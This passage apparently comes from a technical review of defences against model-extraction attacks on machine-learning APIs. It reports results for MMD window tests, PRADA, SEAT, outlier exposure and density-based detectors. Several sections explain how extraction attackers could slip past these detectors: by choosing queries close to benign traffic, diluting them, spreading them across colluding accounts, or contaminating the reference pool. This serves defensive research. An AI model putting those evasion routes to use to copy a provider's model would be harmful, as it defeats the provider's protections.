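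But between 16% and 27% of the clients that ATOM flagged were honest. If half the test clients on Cora were attackers, ATOM's false positive rate there would be about 22%, far too high for a service where attackers are rare. The test attacks also came from the same three algorithms as the training attacks, so the results don't show whether ATOM can detect a new strategy. All the queries were simulated, and Cheng and colleagues leave detecting attacks from several accounts to future work.

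The order of queries also takes time to become informative. ATOM did about as well as the alternatives after the first quarter of the queries, and better only later. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) criticises this kind of delay and proposes altering the answer to every out-of-distribution query immediately, without storing history. That approach needs queries that are recognisably out-of-distribution, which ATOM's fixed graph doesn't allow.

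Yao and colleagues expected FDINet to transfer to language models but tested it only on images. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark for language models, uses MMD, PRADA and SEAT as its query detectors.

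## Do these detectors work on the traffic of a language-model API?

Most of the detectors described so far protect image classifiers. An attacker extracting a language model can send ordinary text, so a detector can't look for pixel noise, perturbed pictures or traces of an image generator. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether MMD with an off-the-shelf encoder can detect extraction queries written in text. They compared it with PRADA, SEAT and four other methods on the same queries.

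### The traffic-window test

VarDetect and SEAT train an encoder on the protected model's data. This detector uses bge-small-en-v1.5 without further training. It is a small public encoder that converts English text into an embedding of 384 numbers. The detector scales every embedding to length 1, so the distance between two queries depends only on the angle between their embeddings.

The provider needs a collection of benign queries, but no attack examples or auxiliary outliers. It sets aside 20% of those queries to measure false alarms and uses the other 80% as the reference pool. The threshold is the 95th percentile of MMD scores between benign batches from that pool. The detector flags an incoming window of 1,500 queries if the window's average MMD score against 20 reference batches exceeds the threshold.

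The computation is modest. A complete run on one dataset, starting with no stored embeddings, took about 1.3 seconds per window.

### Results on fourteen pairs of attack and benign queries

Liu and colleagues paired attack queries with benign queries for the same service, using four families of attacks. Query-Efficient-Med sends machine-generated medical questions, and the benign queries are medical questions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Model-Leeching wraps questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, in a prompt template, and the benign queries are the original questions. MeaeQ selects text derived from Wikipedia. BERT-API targets models built on BERT, an older language model, and sends either strings of random words or real Wikipedia text.

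For every pair, the researchers scored 50 benign windows, 50 windows of extraction queries alone, and 50 mixed windows at each of four fractions of extraction queries. Across three random seeds, this made 12,600 windows in total. The detector flagged 0.3% of benign windows. It detected 59.0% of windows with 5% extraction queries, 93.7% of those with 10%, and all of those with 25% or more.

The average at 5% hides large differences between the pairs.

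| Attack | Benign queries | Detected at 5% | Detected at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-Efficient-Med | Medical questions from WildChat | 46.7% | 100% |
| Model-Leeching | SQuAD questions | 100% | 100% |
| MeaeQ | Hate-speech dataset | 54.0% | 100% |
| MeaeQ | News articles (AG News) | 28.0% | 99.3% |
| MeaeQ | Film reviews (SST-2) | 94.7% | 100% |
| MeaeQ | Film reviews (IMDB) | 100% | 100% |
| BERT-API, random words | Film reviews (SST-2) | 88.0% | 100% |
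| BERT-API, random words | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 65.3% | 100% |
| BERT-API, random words | Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 86.0% | 100% |
| BERT-API, random words | Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 90.7% | 100% |
| BERT-API, Wikipedia text | Film reviews (SST-2) | 52.7% | 100% |
| BERT-API, Wikipedia text | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 11.3% | 100% |
| BERT-API, Wikipedia text | Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 4.0% | 60.7% |
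| BERT-API, Wikipedia text | Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 4.0% | 51.3% |

Wikipedia text was harder to detect than random words on all four BERT-API services. It was hardest to detect on SQuAD and BoolQ, which are built from Wikipedia articles. An attacker who picks a source close to what honest clients send can therefore go almost unnoticed at 5%. If successive windows were independent, a detector with a 4% detection rate would take 25 windows on average to catch the attacker. By then the attacker would have 25 × 75 = 1,875 answers, more than the 1,600 that the smallest attack in the PRADA experiments needed.

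Model-Leeching was the easiest attack to detect, although the attack and benign queries both consist of SQuAD questions. The main difference is the template around the attacker's questions, so the detector is probably responding to the template. Honest companies also wrap their users' text in templates when they build software on an API, so the perfect score on this pair gives no evidence that MMD can tell extraction from that kind of use.

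The result for a given pair also depended heavily on the random seed. Over three seeds, the detection rate at 5% had a standard deviation of 37 points for Query-Efficient-Med and 28 points for MeaeQ against news articles. The average over all fourteen pairs varied by only 1.7 points because the changes in different pairs cancelled out. A provider with one service and one reference pool wouldn't benefit from that averaging.

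Attackers who chose queries resembling benign text reduced detection somewhat at the lowest attacker fraction, but they also got a worse copy of the model.

### How large the window has to be

Liu and colleagues varied the window size on five of the fourteen pairs. When 5% of the queries were extraction queries, the detection rate rose from 1.2% for windows of 100 queries to 74.4% for windows of 1,500. When 10% were, it rose from 4.8% to 93.6%. The false positive rate stayed between 0.0% and 1.2%. These five pairs were easier than the full set, on which the detection rate was 59.0% with 5% extraction queries and windows of 1,500.

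A 100-query window at 5% holds only five extraction queries, so the near-total failure there is expected. When extraction queries made up at least a quarter of the window, detection stayed close to 100% at every size tested. This fits the dilution law, under which signal relative to noise grows with ρ²*n*. A window of 100 with 25 extraction queries has ρ²*n* = 6.25, which gives a stronger signal than a window of 1,500 with 75, where ρ²*n* = 3.75.

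A provider could therefore use both short and long windows. Short windows for individual accounts would catch an attacker who sends little besides extraction queries after about 100 queries. Long windows pooled across accounts would cover attackers who dilute their queries or spread them out. Liu and colleagues did not try this combination. Running more tests would produce more false alarms.

### Six alternatives under the same conditions

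The six other methods come from different settings, so Liu and colleagues adapted them to score windows of 1,500 queries and set their thresholds with the same benign data. Three of them average a score over the queries in a window. The first score is the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the benign embeddings. The second is DATE's anomaly score, which comes from a network trained on benign text to spot words that another program has replaced. The third, pseudo-class energy, measures how well a query fits clusters of the benign embeddings.

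The other three measure how the queries in a window relate to each other. SEAT's score is the share of query pairs that are unusually similar, and PRADA's comes from the distances between nearest neighbours. CAP is a defence that normally alters the model's outputs, but here its score measures how much of the embedding space the queries cover.

| Detector | False positives | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
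|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Pseudo-class energy | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| CAP | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 86.0% | 95.4% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

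Mahalanobis distance was the only alternative to beat MMD at any attacker fraction. At an attacker fraction of 5%, it detected 70.5% of windows, but it also flagged 14.2% of benign windows. A provider that scored 1,000 benign windows a day would get 142 false alarms from Mahalanobis distance and three from MMD.

Mahalanobis distance does better in the results for individual pairs. Against MeaeQ on the hate-speech dataset, with 5% extraction queries, it caught 99.3% of windows with no false alarms, while MMD caught 54.0%. Against MeaeQ on news articles, it caught 98.7% with a false positive rate of 0.7%, while MMD caught 28.0%. It was weaker than MMD when the BERT-API attacker sent Wikipedia text to the MNLI, SQuAD and BoolQ services. With 25% extraction queries, it caught between 57% and 68% of those windows, while MMD caught them all. The average Mahalanobis distance from the benign centre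 changes little when extraction queries lie about as far out as benign ones. MMD also compares how the queries are arranged around that centre.

Most of the false alarms came from a few runs. On the medical pair, Mahalanobis distance had a false positive rate of 33.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.1 points over three seeds. Those figures are possible only if the detector flagged every benign window on one seed and none on the other two. The figures for Model-Leeching and BoolQ imply the same pattern, with one seed at 100% and the others at or near zero. Without those runs, the average false positive rate would be about 5%, as expected from a 95th-percentile threshold.

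The probable cause is the way the benign data were split. The average of 1,500 distances hardly varies between windows from the same held-out queries, so if those queries lie slightly further from the centre than the reference pool, every window can cross the threshold. A provider could discover the problem by scoring fresh benign windows before deploying the detector, but it would then need a different threshold or more reference data.

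Four of the adapted methods, PRADA, SEAT, CAP and DATE, flagged windows with unusually high or unusually low scores. In a separate comparison, SEAT detected 64.3% of pure attack windows when only a high share of similar query pairs counted as suspicious, and 100% when a low share counted too. Since 64.3% is nine in fourteen, this suggests that extraction queries resembled each other less than benign queries did in the other five pairs tested. Counting low shares also raised SEAT's false positive rate from 7.0% to 13.0%. MMD doesn't require this choice because any difference between the distributions increases it.

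A score that can move in either direction can also pass back through the benign range as the share of extraction queries grows. When the BERT-API attacker sent Wikipedia text to the film-review service, PRADA flagged 68.7% of windows in which 25% of the queries were extraction queries, none at 50%, and all of them at 100%. For MeaeQ on the SST-2 film reviews, it flagged 36.0% of windows at 50% and none at 100%. In both cases, an attacker could avoid detection by sending more extraction queries.

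### PRADA and SEAT under their original rules

Liu and colleagues also ran the older detectors with their original decision rules on streams of queries from simulated benign users and attackers. These tests contained no mixed traffic, so they were the easiest case for the detectors.

| Detector | Attackers flagged | Benign users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 49.0% | 51.6% |
| SEAT | 15.0% | 14.3% |
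| CAP's coverage score | 21.4% | 1.9% |

On text, PRADA flagged benign users slightly more often than attackers, although in its original tests on images it had caught every attack with hardly any false alarms. PRADA assumes that the distances between a benign client's queries follow a bell curve, and about half of the benign text streams evidently violated that assumption, possibly because a text dataset can contain groups of near-identical sentences among many unrelated ones, which would make the distribution lopsided.

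SEAT counts near-copies, but the attackers in this test sent different passages or questions, so they had little reason to produce more near-copies than honest users did. Liu and colleagues also kept only SEAT's rule for counting similar pairs within an account, and do not describe the adversarial training of a text encoder that gave SEAT its name. The poor result therefore applies to the counting rule. A version with an encoder trained to recognise paraphrases might do better against attackers who reword their queries.

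New thresholds and longer windows partly restored PRADA's performance. Under the common protocol, its false positive rate fell from 51.6% to 7.3%, and it detected 77.8% of pure attack windows. SEAT's false positive rate barely changed, at 13.6%, but its detection of pure attacks rose from 15.0% to 100%. A provider reusing an image detector on text would at least have to recalibrate it on benign text.

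### Why there were so few false alarms

The false positive rate was 0.3% instead of about 5%, probably because MMD averages each incoming window's score over 20 reference batches but takes its threshold from single comparisons. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference, but their results with other numbers of batches allow a closer check of this inference.

When both samples are benign and large, a quarter of the variance of a single MMD score comes from comparisons within the incoming window. The other three quarters involve the reference batch. If the batches are independent, averaging over *L* of them reduces the variance to

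(1 + 3/*L*) / 4

of its original value. The next table compares the false positive rates that this formula predicts, if the scores roughly follow a bell curve, with those that Liu and colleagues measured.

| Reference batches per window | Predicted false positives | Measured false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The match is rough, but the large drop from one batch to five appears in both columns. Five batches therefore give nearly all the benefit of 20, with fewer resources.

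Averaging did not reduce detection. At an attacker fraction of 5%, MMD detected 56.4% of windows with one reference batch and 60.9% with 20. But averaging does affect the comparison with the other methods, which don't draw reference batches for each window and so don't get the stricter threshold. The main results compare MMD at a false positive rate of 0.3% with alternatives at 7% to 17%. Liu and colleagues do not report how the methods rank at the same false positive rate.

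The fourteen pairs behind the 0.3% also almost certainly include duplicate sets of benign windows, because for each BERT-API service, six of the seven detectors have exactly the same false positive rate in the random-word test as in the Wikipedia test. Without the duplicates, there are ten sets, with about four false alarms in 1,500 windows. The rate hardly changes, but it is less certain because it is based on fewer windows.

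The benign windows were also unusually uniform. The researchers drew each at random from a held-out part of the dataset that supplied the reference pool, so the experiment did not include, for example, a customer who asks only about tax law for a week. The 0.3% false alarm rate therefore covers only alarms caused by chance, which are probably the smallest part of the problem for a provider with many different customers.

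The protected services are narrow too. Twelve of the fourteen pairs protect a model that does a single task, such as rating a film review or answering a question about a passage. Only the medical pair uses real messages to a chatbot as its benign traffic, and those messages all concern one subject.

### The same test on recorded chatbot traffic

Khilar used the MMD test as a baseline in an experiment with a wider range of benign traffic. The traffic came from WildChat and was not limited to one subject. Each IP address counted as an account, and each window contained a week's queries from a few hundred accounts. In the simulated campaigns, 50 colluding accounts replaced ordinary ones and together sent about 1,640 queries a week, with each account sending about as many as a typical user.

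Khilar set the thresholds using earlier weeks, with a target false positive rate of 1%. Over 24 test weeks, the MMD test raised an alarm in 11.6% of the windows that contained no campaign. These false alarms did not inflate the detection rates, because Khilar counted a campaign as detected only if the alarm disappeared when the campaign's queries were removed.

| The colluding accounts send | Detected by MMD |
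|---|---|
| Generated mathematics problems (MetaMathQA) | 60% |
| Generated programming tasks (Magicoder) | 32% |
| Generated instructions on many subjects (Alpaca) | 1% |

Khilar's test missed most of the programming campaigns and almost all of the broad ones, even though colluders made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in a window. Liu and colleagues detected every window with 25% extraction queries. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Khilar used another encoder, set thresholds differently, and measured colluders as a share of accounts instead of queries. The narrow mathematics campaign was easier to detect than the broad instruction dataset, as one would expect if MMD responds to queries concentrated on subjects that ordinary users seldom raise.

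Khilar also measured how well the MMD score separates weeks with a mathematics campaign from weeks without one across all thresholds. The AUROC was 94%, so campaign weeks usually scored higher. With a threshold chosen afterwards to produce exactly 1% false alarms, MMD caught 58% of the campaign weeks. A provider could not choose a threshold that way in advance, and the thresholds that Khilar took from earlier weeks produced more than eleven times the intended number of false alarms.

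## How much do the detectors depend on the defender's data?

Every detector in this family depends on data that the provider gathered in advance, as Khilar's thresholds do, but the designs need different data. The table lists the most demanding design first.

| What the provider must hold | Detectors | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of attack queries | ATOM | A new attack differs from the examples |
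| Auxiliary outliers and the protected model's training data | VarDetect, FDINet, outlier exposure | The outliers resemble no real attack |
| The training data without outliers | SEAT, SAME, ADD | Honest queries differ from the training data |
| Past benign queries | The MMD traffic-window test | The past queries include attacks or are out of date |

The data lower in the table are easier to get but less trustworthy. A provider chooses its own training data, whereas clients write the traffic, and some of those clients may be attackers. Providers of language models have little choice but to use traffic, because their models learn mostly from documents, which are a poor sample of the requests that honest clients send.

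### A classifier trained against web photographs

Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, trained a classifier to separate ordinary queries from attack queries. They designed it for Knockoff, an attack that sends a model unrelated photographs from public collections. They first confirmed that the attack works by using 100,000 ImageNet photographs to copy five image classifiers. The copy of the traffic-sign model reached 94.8% accuracy, against 98.1% for the original, and the copy of a model that grades eye disease reached 53.5%, against 71.1%.

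Atli and colleagues built their detector from ResNet101, a network already trained on ImageNet. They replaced its last layer with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the network's features into a probability, and kept the other layers fixed. They fitted the new layer on the protected model's training images and 90,000 ImageNet photographs.

In the test, honest clients sent the protected model's test images. Attackers sent either 10,000 other ImageNet photographs or 20,000 photographs from OpenImages, a collection the detector was not trained on. The last column of the table gives the best result among three existing scores that need no outliers, with their thresholds set to flag 5% of honest queries.

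| Protected classifier | ImageNet queries flagged | OpenImages queries flagged | Honest queries flagged | ImageNet queries flagged by the best score without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease | 99% | 99% | 1% | 99% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 99% | 1% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% | 4% | 91% |
| Bird species | 93% | 93% | 7% | 43% |
| Caltech (256 kinds of object) | 63% | 61% | 41–44% | 13% |

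The outliers made the biggest difference for the bird classifier. On the first three classifiers, a score without outliers did nearly as well, but the best such score varied between classifiers, so a provider without attack data wouldn't know which one to choose.

On Caltech, the detector was too inaccurate to use. ImageNet contains 42% of the Caltech categories, so many honest queries show the same kinds of objects as the outliers. Atli and colleagues may have made this worse by removing the overlapping categories from the benign training images. If the honest test queries still included those categories, the detector had no benign examples of them to learn from. Atli and colleagues conclude that the method suits models with a specific task better than general-purpose ones.

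Because the detector evaluates each query separately, an attacker gains nothing by using many accounts. But using it to filter queries to the bird classifier would also block 7% of pictures from legitimate users.

The result also depends on ResNet101's original training. On the bird data, a smaller ResNet trained from scratch flagged 95% of attack queries and 18% of honest ones, while the pre-trained network flagged 93% and 7%. The pre-trained network flagged fewer honest queries because it had been trained on a large labelled collection that someone else had assembled. The attack queries came from the same collection.

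Pal and colleagues object that this detector needs the attacker's dataset, a requirement they call unrealistic. The outliers and the attack queries did come from the same collection in the ImageNet test, but detection rates were almost the same in the OpenImages test, where they came from different ones. The provider evidently doesn't need the attacker's own collection, but it does need one of the same kind, since ImageNet and OpenImages both consist of varied photographs from the web. Atli and colleagues didn't test perturbed seeds or generated pictures. A slightly altered photograph of a bird still looks like a bird, so this detector might well let it through.

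VarDetect builds its outliers with noise, based on a different guess about the attack. On the CIFAR data, these outliers worked against perturbed images but not against photographs. Both designs avoid using the attacker's queries but still rely on an assumption about what those queries look like.

### When the attacker has data like the provider's

An attacker who wants to copy a bird classifier can collect bird photographs from a search engine or buy them from a data vendor. Atli and colleagues argue that no out-of-distribution detector can work against this attacker, and that the share of legitimate queries their own detector accepts would fall to 50%.

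That figure describes a classifier trained to separate two identical sets, which can only guess. A detector already trained against ImageNet, by contrast, would still accept about 93% of honest bird pictures, but also about 93% of the attacker's. An alarm would give the provider no information in either case.

This argument is about identical distributions, and Atli and colleagues didn't run the attack. Collections of similar pictures usually differ in some way. ADD, for example, completely separated CIFAR-100 photographs from CIFAR-10 ones with eight queries. How closely an attacker's data must match the defender's therefore depends on the detector.

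Queries closer to the model's task also tend to produce a better copy, so attackers have a reason to use them even without a detector. When Atli and colleagues used retina scans as queries against the other four classifiers, the copies reached only 3.9% to 41.9% accuracy.

### Why training on normal data alone can fail

A provider could try to avoid using outliers for training by fitting a generative model to benign data only. The model learns a probability density, which should be high for inputs like its training data and low for everything else. The provider would then flag queries with low density.

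Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a generative model can assign higher densities to unfamiliar images than to images like those it was trained on. They trained Glow, a generative network that calculates densities exactly, on CIFAR-10. They measured density in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits required to encode each pixel value with the model, so fewer bits mean a higher density. The CIFAR-10 test images took 3.46 bits per dimension, while photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, took 2.39.

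Over all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, the model's density for a typical house number is about 2<sup>3,300</sup> times its density for a typical CIFAR-10 image. A provider that flagged low-density images would therefore flag honest clients first.

The same thing happened with a Glow model trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits. The digits took 1.83 bits, against 2.96 for clothing. VAEs and PixelCNN, a third type of generative model, also gave higher densities to the unfamiliar dataset in both cases. The effect doesn't hold in reverse, however, as a model trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10 images.

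A simple example shows how foreign data can get a high density. Suppose a model has learned that each of the 3,072 pixel values follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest for an image with every value at 0, but random draws from the model would almost never produce one. Images that vary less than the training data can therefore get higher densities than the training data. Nalisnick and colleagues analyze a simplified version of Glow and attribute the gap to the means and variances of the two sets of images and the curvature of the model's density.

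The provider could flag batches whose average density is either unusually high or unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tests this idea and describes a case where it fails. For a Glow model trained on faces, batches of CIFAR images had an average density closer to the expected value than batches of new faces did. No threshold could reject the CIFAR images without also rejecting the faces. The overlap was smaller for a VAE and a PixelCNN, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the data.

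SAME also doesn't need outliers. It doesn't use densities, but it could have a similar weakness if plain images are easy to reconstruct. Xie and colleagues didn't test it on CIFAR-10 with plainer photographs, such as house numbers.

### Teaching the detector with outliers

Outlier exposure gives a network examples of what benign data are not. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers to minimise

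E<sub>benign</sub>[*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)] + λ E<sub>outlier</sub>[*H*(*U*, *f*(*x*′))].

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the correct label *y* of a benign input *x*. In the second term, *x*′ is an outlier, *U* gives every class the same probability, and *H* is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the classifier's probabilities *f*(*x*′) equal *U*. With ten classes, the lowest value is 2.30. If the classifier gives one class a probability of 91% and the others 1% each, the value is 4.15. Training therefore discourages confident answers on outliers, and the detector flags inputs for which the classifier's highest probability is low.

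The next table shows the share of benign inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of anomalous images or 90% of anomalous texts. The test anomalies came from different datasets than the outliers.

| Classifier | Outliers used in training | Benign inputs flagged without outliers | With outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Web images | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Web images | 34.9% | 9.5% |
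| CIFAR-100 | Web images | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Newsgroup posts | Wikipedia sentences | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| Questions | Wikipedia sentences | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| Film reviews | Wikipedia sentences | 74.9% | 27.3% |

Training on outliers can help a network detect inputs that don't resemble them. The house-number classifier, for example, was trained with natural images as outliers and became better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs. Outliers therefore don't have to look like the attack, but some collections improve detection much more than others.

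Hendrycks and colleagues tried making outliers by adding noise to benign images, much as VarDetect does. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new anomalies. They report this failure for complex image sets. This may be why VarDetect did badly on CIFAR but still caught photographs on the simpler clothing, traffic-sign and house-number data.

Detection also improved when the outlier images were more varied. The measure here is average area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector finds anomalies with few false alarms. The CIFAR-10 detector scored 78.5% with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes, 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50. The number of images mattered less, since 50,000 of the 80 million available web images did almost as well as larger samples.

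Outliers can also be too easy to recognise, in which case a network may learn superficial differences, such as formatting, that an attacker wouldn't reproduce. In the text experiments, detection improved significantly when Hendrycks and colleagues processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the benign text.

Training with outliers only partly corrected the generative models' mistakes. A PixelCNN++ model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 15.8% on house numbers, much worse than chance. Adding outliers to the training raised it to 75.8%, but a threshold that caught 95% of the house numbers would still have flagged 86.9% of the CIFAR-10 images.

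A provider with a narrow service may need very few outliers. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) trained detectors to treat a single ImageNet class as normal. An ordinary classifier trained with 256 random outliers outperformed the best existing methods, and one well-chosen outlier was enough for an AUROC of 79.3%. The detectors needed more outliers when the normal data combined many classes, which is closer to the traffic of a general-purpose API. Random web images also did little to help them detect subtle anomalies, such as defects in manufactured parts.

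Methods that pull normal data towards one point and push outliers away worked better than ordinary classifiers when there were fewer than 32 outliers. VarDetect uses two target regions on a similar principle.

Detecting extraction is harder than these benchmarks suggest because the attacker chooses the queries, which may be unlike any of the outliers used in training. In the SAME experiments, outlier exposure had an AUROC of only 77.4% on CIFAR-100 photographs sent to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues report an average of 97.8% for CIFAR-10. Part of that gap is probably because CIFAR-100 is unusually similar to CIFAR-10. The two groups also used different outliers.

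Text services have the same problem. Wikipedia sentences would be good outliers for training a detector to protect a film-review service from MeaeQ, which takes its queries from Wikipedia. But if the service answers questions about Wikipedia articles, the same sentences would resemble honest queries, and the detector could learn to flag legitimate customers.

### The choice of encoder

The MMD test needs no outliers or training data of its own, but its encoder was trained on text that someone else selected. Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment on the fourteen pairs of attack and benign queries, using five public encoders and windows of 1,500 queries.

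| Encoder | Benign windows flagged | Detected at 5% | Detected at 10% | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.3% | 52.0% | 97.0% | 94.8% |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 0.3% | 60.9% | 91.4% | 95.1% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.3% | 64.4% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| e5-small-v2 | 1.7% | 71.0% | 96.7% | 95.9% |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.6% | 72.1% | 98.1% | 96.7% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that MMD doesn't depend on one particular encoder. Balanced accuracy supports this, as it stayed between 94.8% and 96.7% across encoders. However, the way they calculate it hides most of the variation. They average the detection rates at five attacker fractions, then average the result with the share of benign windows that the detector doesn't flag. At the three highest fractions, the detector catches nearly everything with nearly every encoder, and a 20-point difference at the 5% fraction changes balanced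 accuracy by only 20 ÷ 5 ÷ 2 = 2 points.

When the attacker diluted the queries, detection at 5% ranged from 52.0% to 72.1% depending on the encoder. This difference is unlikely to be chance, since the average with the default encoder varied by only 1.7 points between random seeds.

A detector that needs only benign data to run may still need attack data to configure well, because benign traffic isn't enough to choose an encoder. It shows only the false positive rate, which was the same for three of the five encoders. Their detection rates at an attacker fraction of 5% still differed by 12 points, which the provider could discover only with examples of attacks. The ranking also changes with the attacker fraction, as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was the worst encoder at 5% but beat the default at 10%.

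### Attack queries in the benign reference

Providers that take their reference set from past traffic risk contaminating it with attack queries. To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues added attack queries to the reference pool, recalculated the threshold, and tested new windows. They averaged the results over the fourteen pairs, using one random seed.

| Attack queries in the reference | Benign windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack queries flagged | Windows with 10% flagged | Pure attack windows flagged |
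|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% | 100% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% | 100% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% | 100% |

The dilution law explains this strange pattern. If a share *c* of the reference consists of the same kind of attack queries as the window, the reference has the mean vector (1 − *c*)μ<sub>b</sub> + *c*μ<sub>a</sub>. Subtracting it from the window's mean leaves (ρ − *c*)(μ<sub>a</sub> − μ<sub>b</sub>), so

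MMD²(window, reference) = (ρ − *c*)² × MMD²(attack, benign).

The detector therefore responds to the difference between the two attack shares, in either direction. In the measurements, it flags 57% to 63% of windows when the shares differ by five points, whether the extra attack queries are in the window or in the reference. It flags 90% to 94% when they differ by ten points and almost none when they are equal.

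Recalibration doesn't solve the problem, because the threshold comes from comparing batches from the reference pool with each other. These batches all contain about the same share of attack queries, so their scores stay low.

The false alarms may appear only after the attack ends. Suppose extraction queries have made up 5% of traffic for months, and the provider uses that traffic as its reference. New windows also contain 5%, so the detector flags only 0.3% of them and seems to be working well. If the attacker stops, the detector starts flagging 62.7% of windows, all of them now benign. The provider might then look for an attack that has just ended.

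A small contamination is harder to notice. At 1%, the false positive rate doesn't change, but detection of windows with 5% attack queries falls by almost half. To find the contamination, the provider would need queries it knows to be benign. Liu and colleagues recommend keeping a trusted core of such queries and controlling how new traffic enters the reference. An advantage of using the protected model's training data as the reference is that attackers' queries don't normally get into them.

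### A narrow reference and a broad one

For every pair except the medical one, Liu and colleagues took benign queries from a dataset for the protected model's own task. A provider of a general chatbot would need a reference covering many subjects.

A simplified example shows what this would change. Suppose the reference is an equal mixture of *K* subjects. Two queries on the same subject have an average similarity *s*, and queries on different subjects have a similarity of zero. A client who asks about only one of these subjects has a squared MMD of

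*s* + *s*/*K* − 2*s*/*K* = *s*(1 − 1/*K*).

An attacker who asks only about a subject missing from a reference of *K* subjects has a squared MMD of *s*(1 + 1/*K*). With one subject in the reference, an honest client who asks only about that subject scores 0 and the attacker scores 2*s*, so the detector can separate them easily. With ten subjects, an honest client who still asks about only one scores 0.9*s* and the attacker scores 1.1*s*, so the client looks almost as unusual as the attacker.

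Pooling traffic from many accounts avoids part of this problem, because the window then covers many subjects too. The detector can still detect a large increase in queries on one subject. But if the attacker's queries cover the same subjects in the same proportions as the reference, the MMD is zero no matter what fraction of the traffic is the attacker's. This may help explain why Khilar's test missed almost all of the campaigns that sent instructions on many subjects.

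## What happens when benign traffic drifts or differs between customers?

A two-sample test such as MMD checks whether recent queries and the benign reference set have different distributions, but it can't identify the cause of a difference. An alarm may come from an attack, from drift (a change over time in what honest customers ask), or from an honest customer whose queries have always been unlike everyone else's.

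### A new use can score like an attack

Suppose a provider launches a translation feature, and 10% of benign traffic moves to it. The dilution law applies to this new use as it does to an attack, so the squared MMD of a window of traffic after the launch is 0.1² = 0.01 times that of a window containing only translation queries.

In the one-dimensional example used for that law, attack embeddings were centred 3 units above the benign mean, and a window with 10% attack queries had a squared MMD of 0.0090. A window with 10% translation queries has the same squared MMD if their embeddings are centred 3 units below the benign mean, with the same spread. The provider could use the witness function to see where the new queries lie, but can't tell from their position whether the people sending them are honest.

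Suppose customers start using the model in a new way, and their queries differ from the old traffic as much as the attacks that Liu and colleagues tested. Once these queries reached 10% of traffic, they would set off false alarms in most windows. Unlike false alarms caused by chance, these would persist until the provider either updated the reference or raised the threshold and missed more attacks.

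Benign traffic can drift even if no customer's queries change. If a customer who sent 10% of the reference queries leaves, the squared MMD between the remaining traffic and the reference is 0.01 times the squared MMD between that customer's queries and everyone else's. A new customer whose queries are equally distant from everyone else's and make up 10% of the window would produce the same score.

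Differences between customers cause a separate problem from drift. If a law firm uses a general chatbot only to summarise court judgments, its queries are far from the pooled average on the first day and stay there. Updating the pooled reference hardly changes the firm's score, because the firm contributes only a small share of the data. Besides the recent reference it needs to handle drift, the provider therefore needs one that suits the customer.

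### How language-model traffic changes

*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of a platform that hosts thousands of language models, covering April 2025 to April 2026. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-R1 dominated the early traffic, but their shares declined as customers moved to newer models, such as Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2, and to a wider range of less popular ones. The median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100, while the median prompt stayed in the thousands.

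Traffic also followed a weekly cycle and was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings. If weekday and weekend customers ask for different things, a reference set of weekday queries could cause false alarms on weekends.

These records contain no prompt text, so they can't show how far the query embeddings moved. They do show that most models, including many heavily used ones, got the majority of their requests from relatively few users. For one popular model, many users became active in the same part of a month. Nixon and colleagues suggest that related accounts or coordinated applications may be responsible, such as customers who spread their requests over several accounts to stay within the platform's limits. A detector that looks for colluding accounts could mistake such customers for an extraction campaign.

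Microsoft Azure's traffic changed too. *AGFT* (2025), a paper about reducing language models' energy use, compares Azure's records from 2023 and 2024 and describes a drastic change in the mix of workloads.

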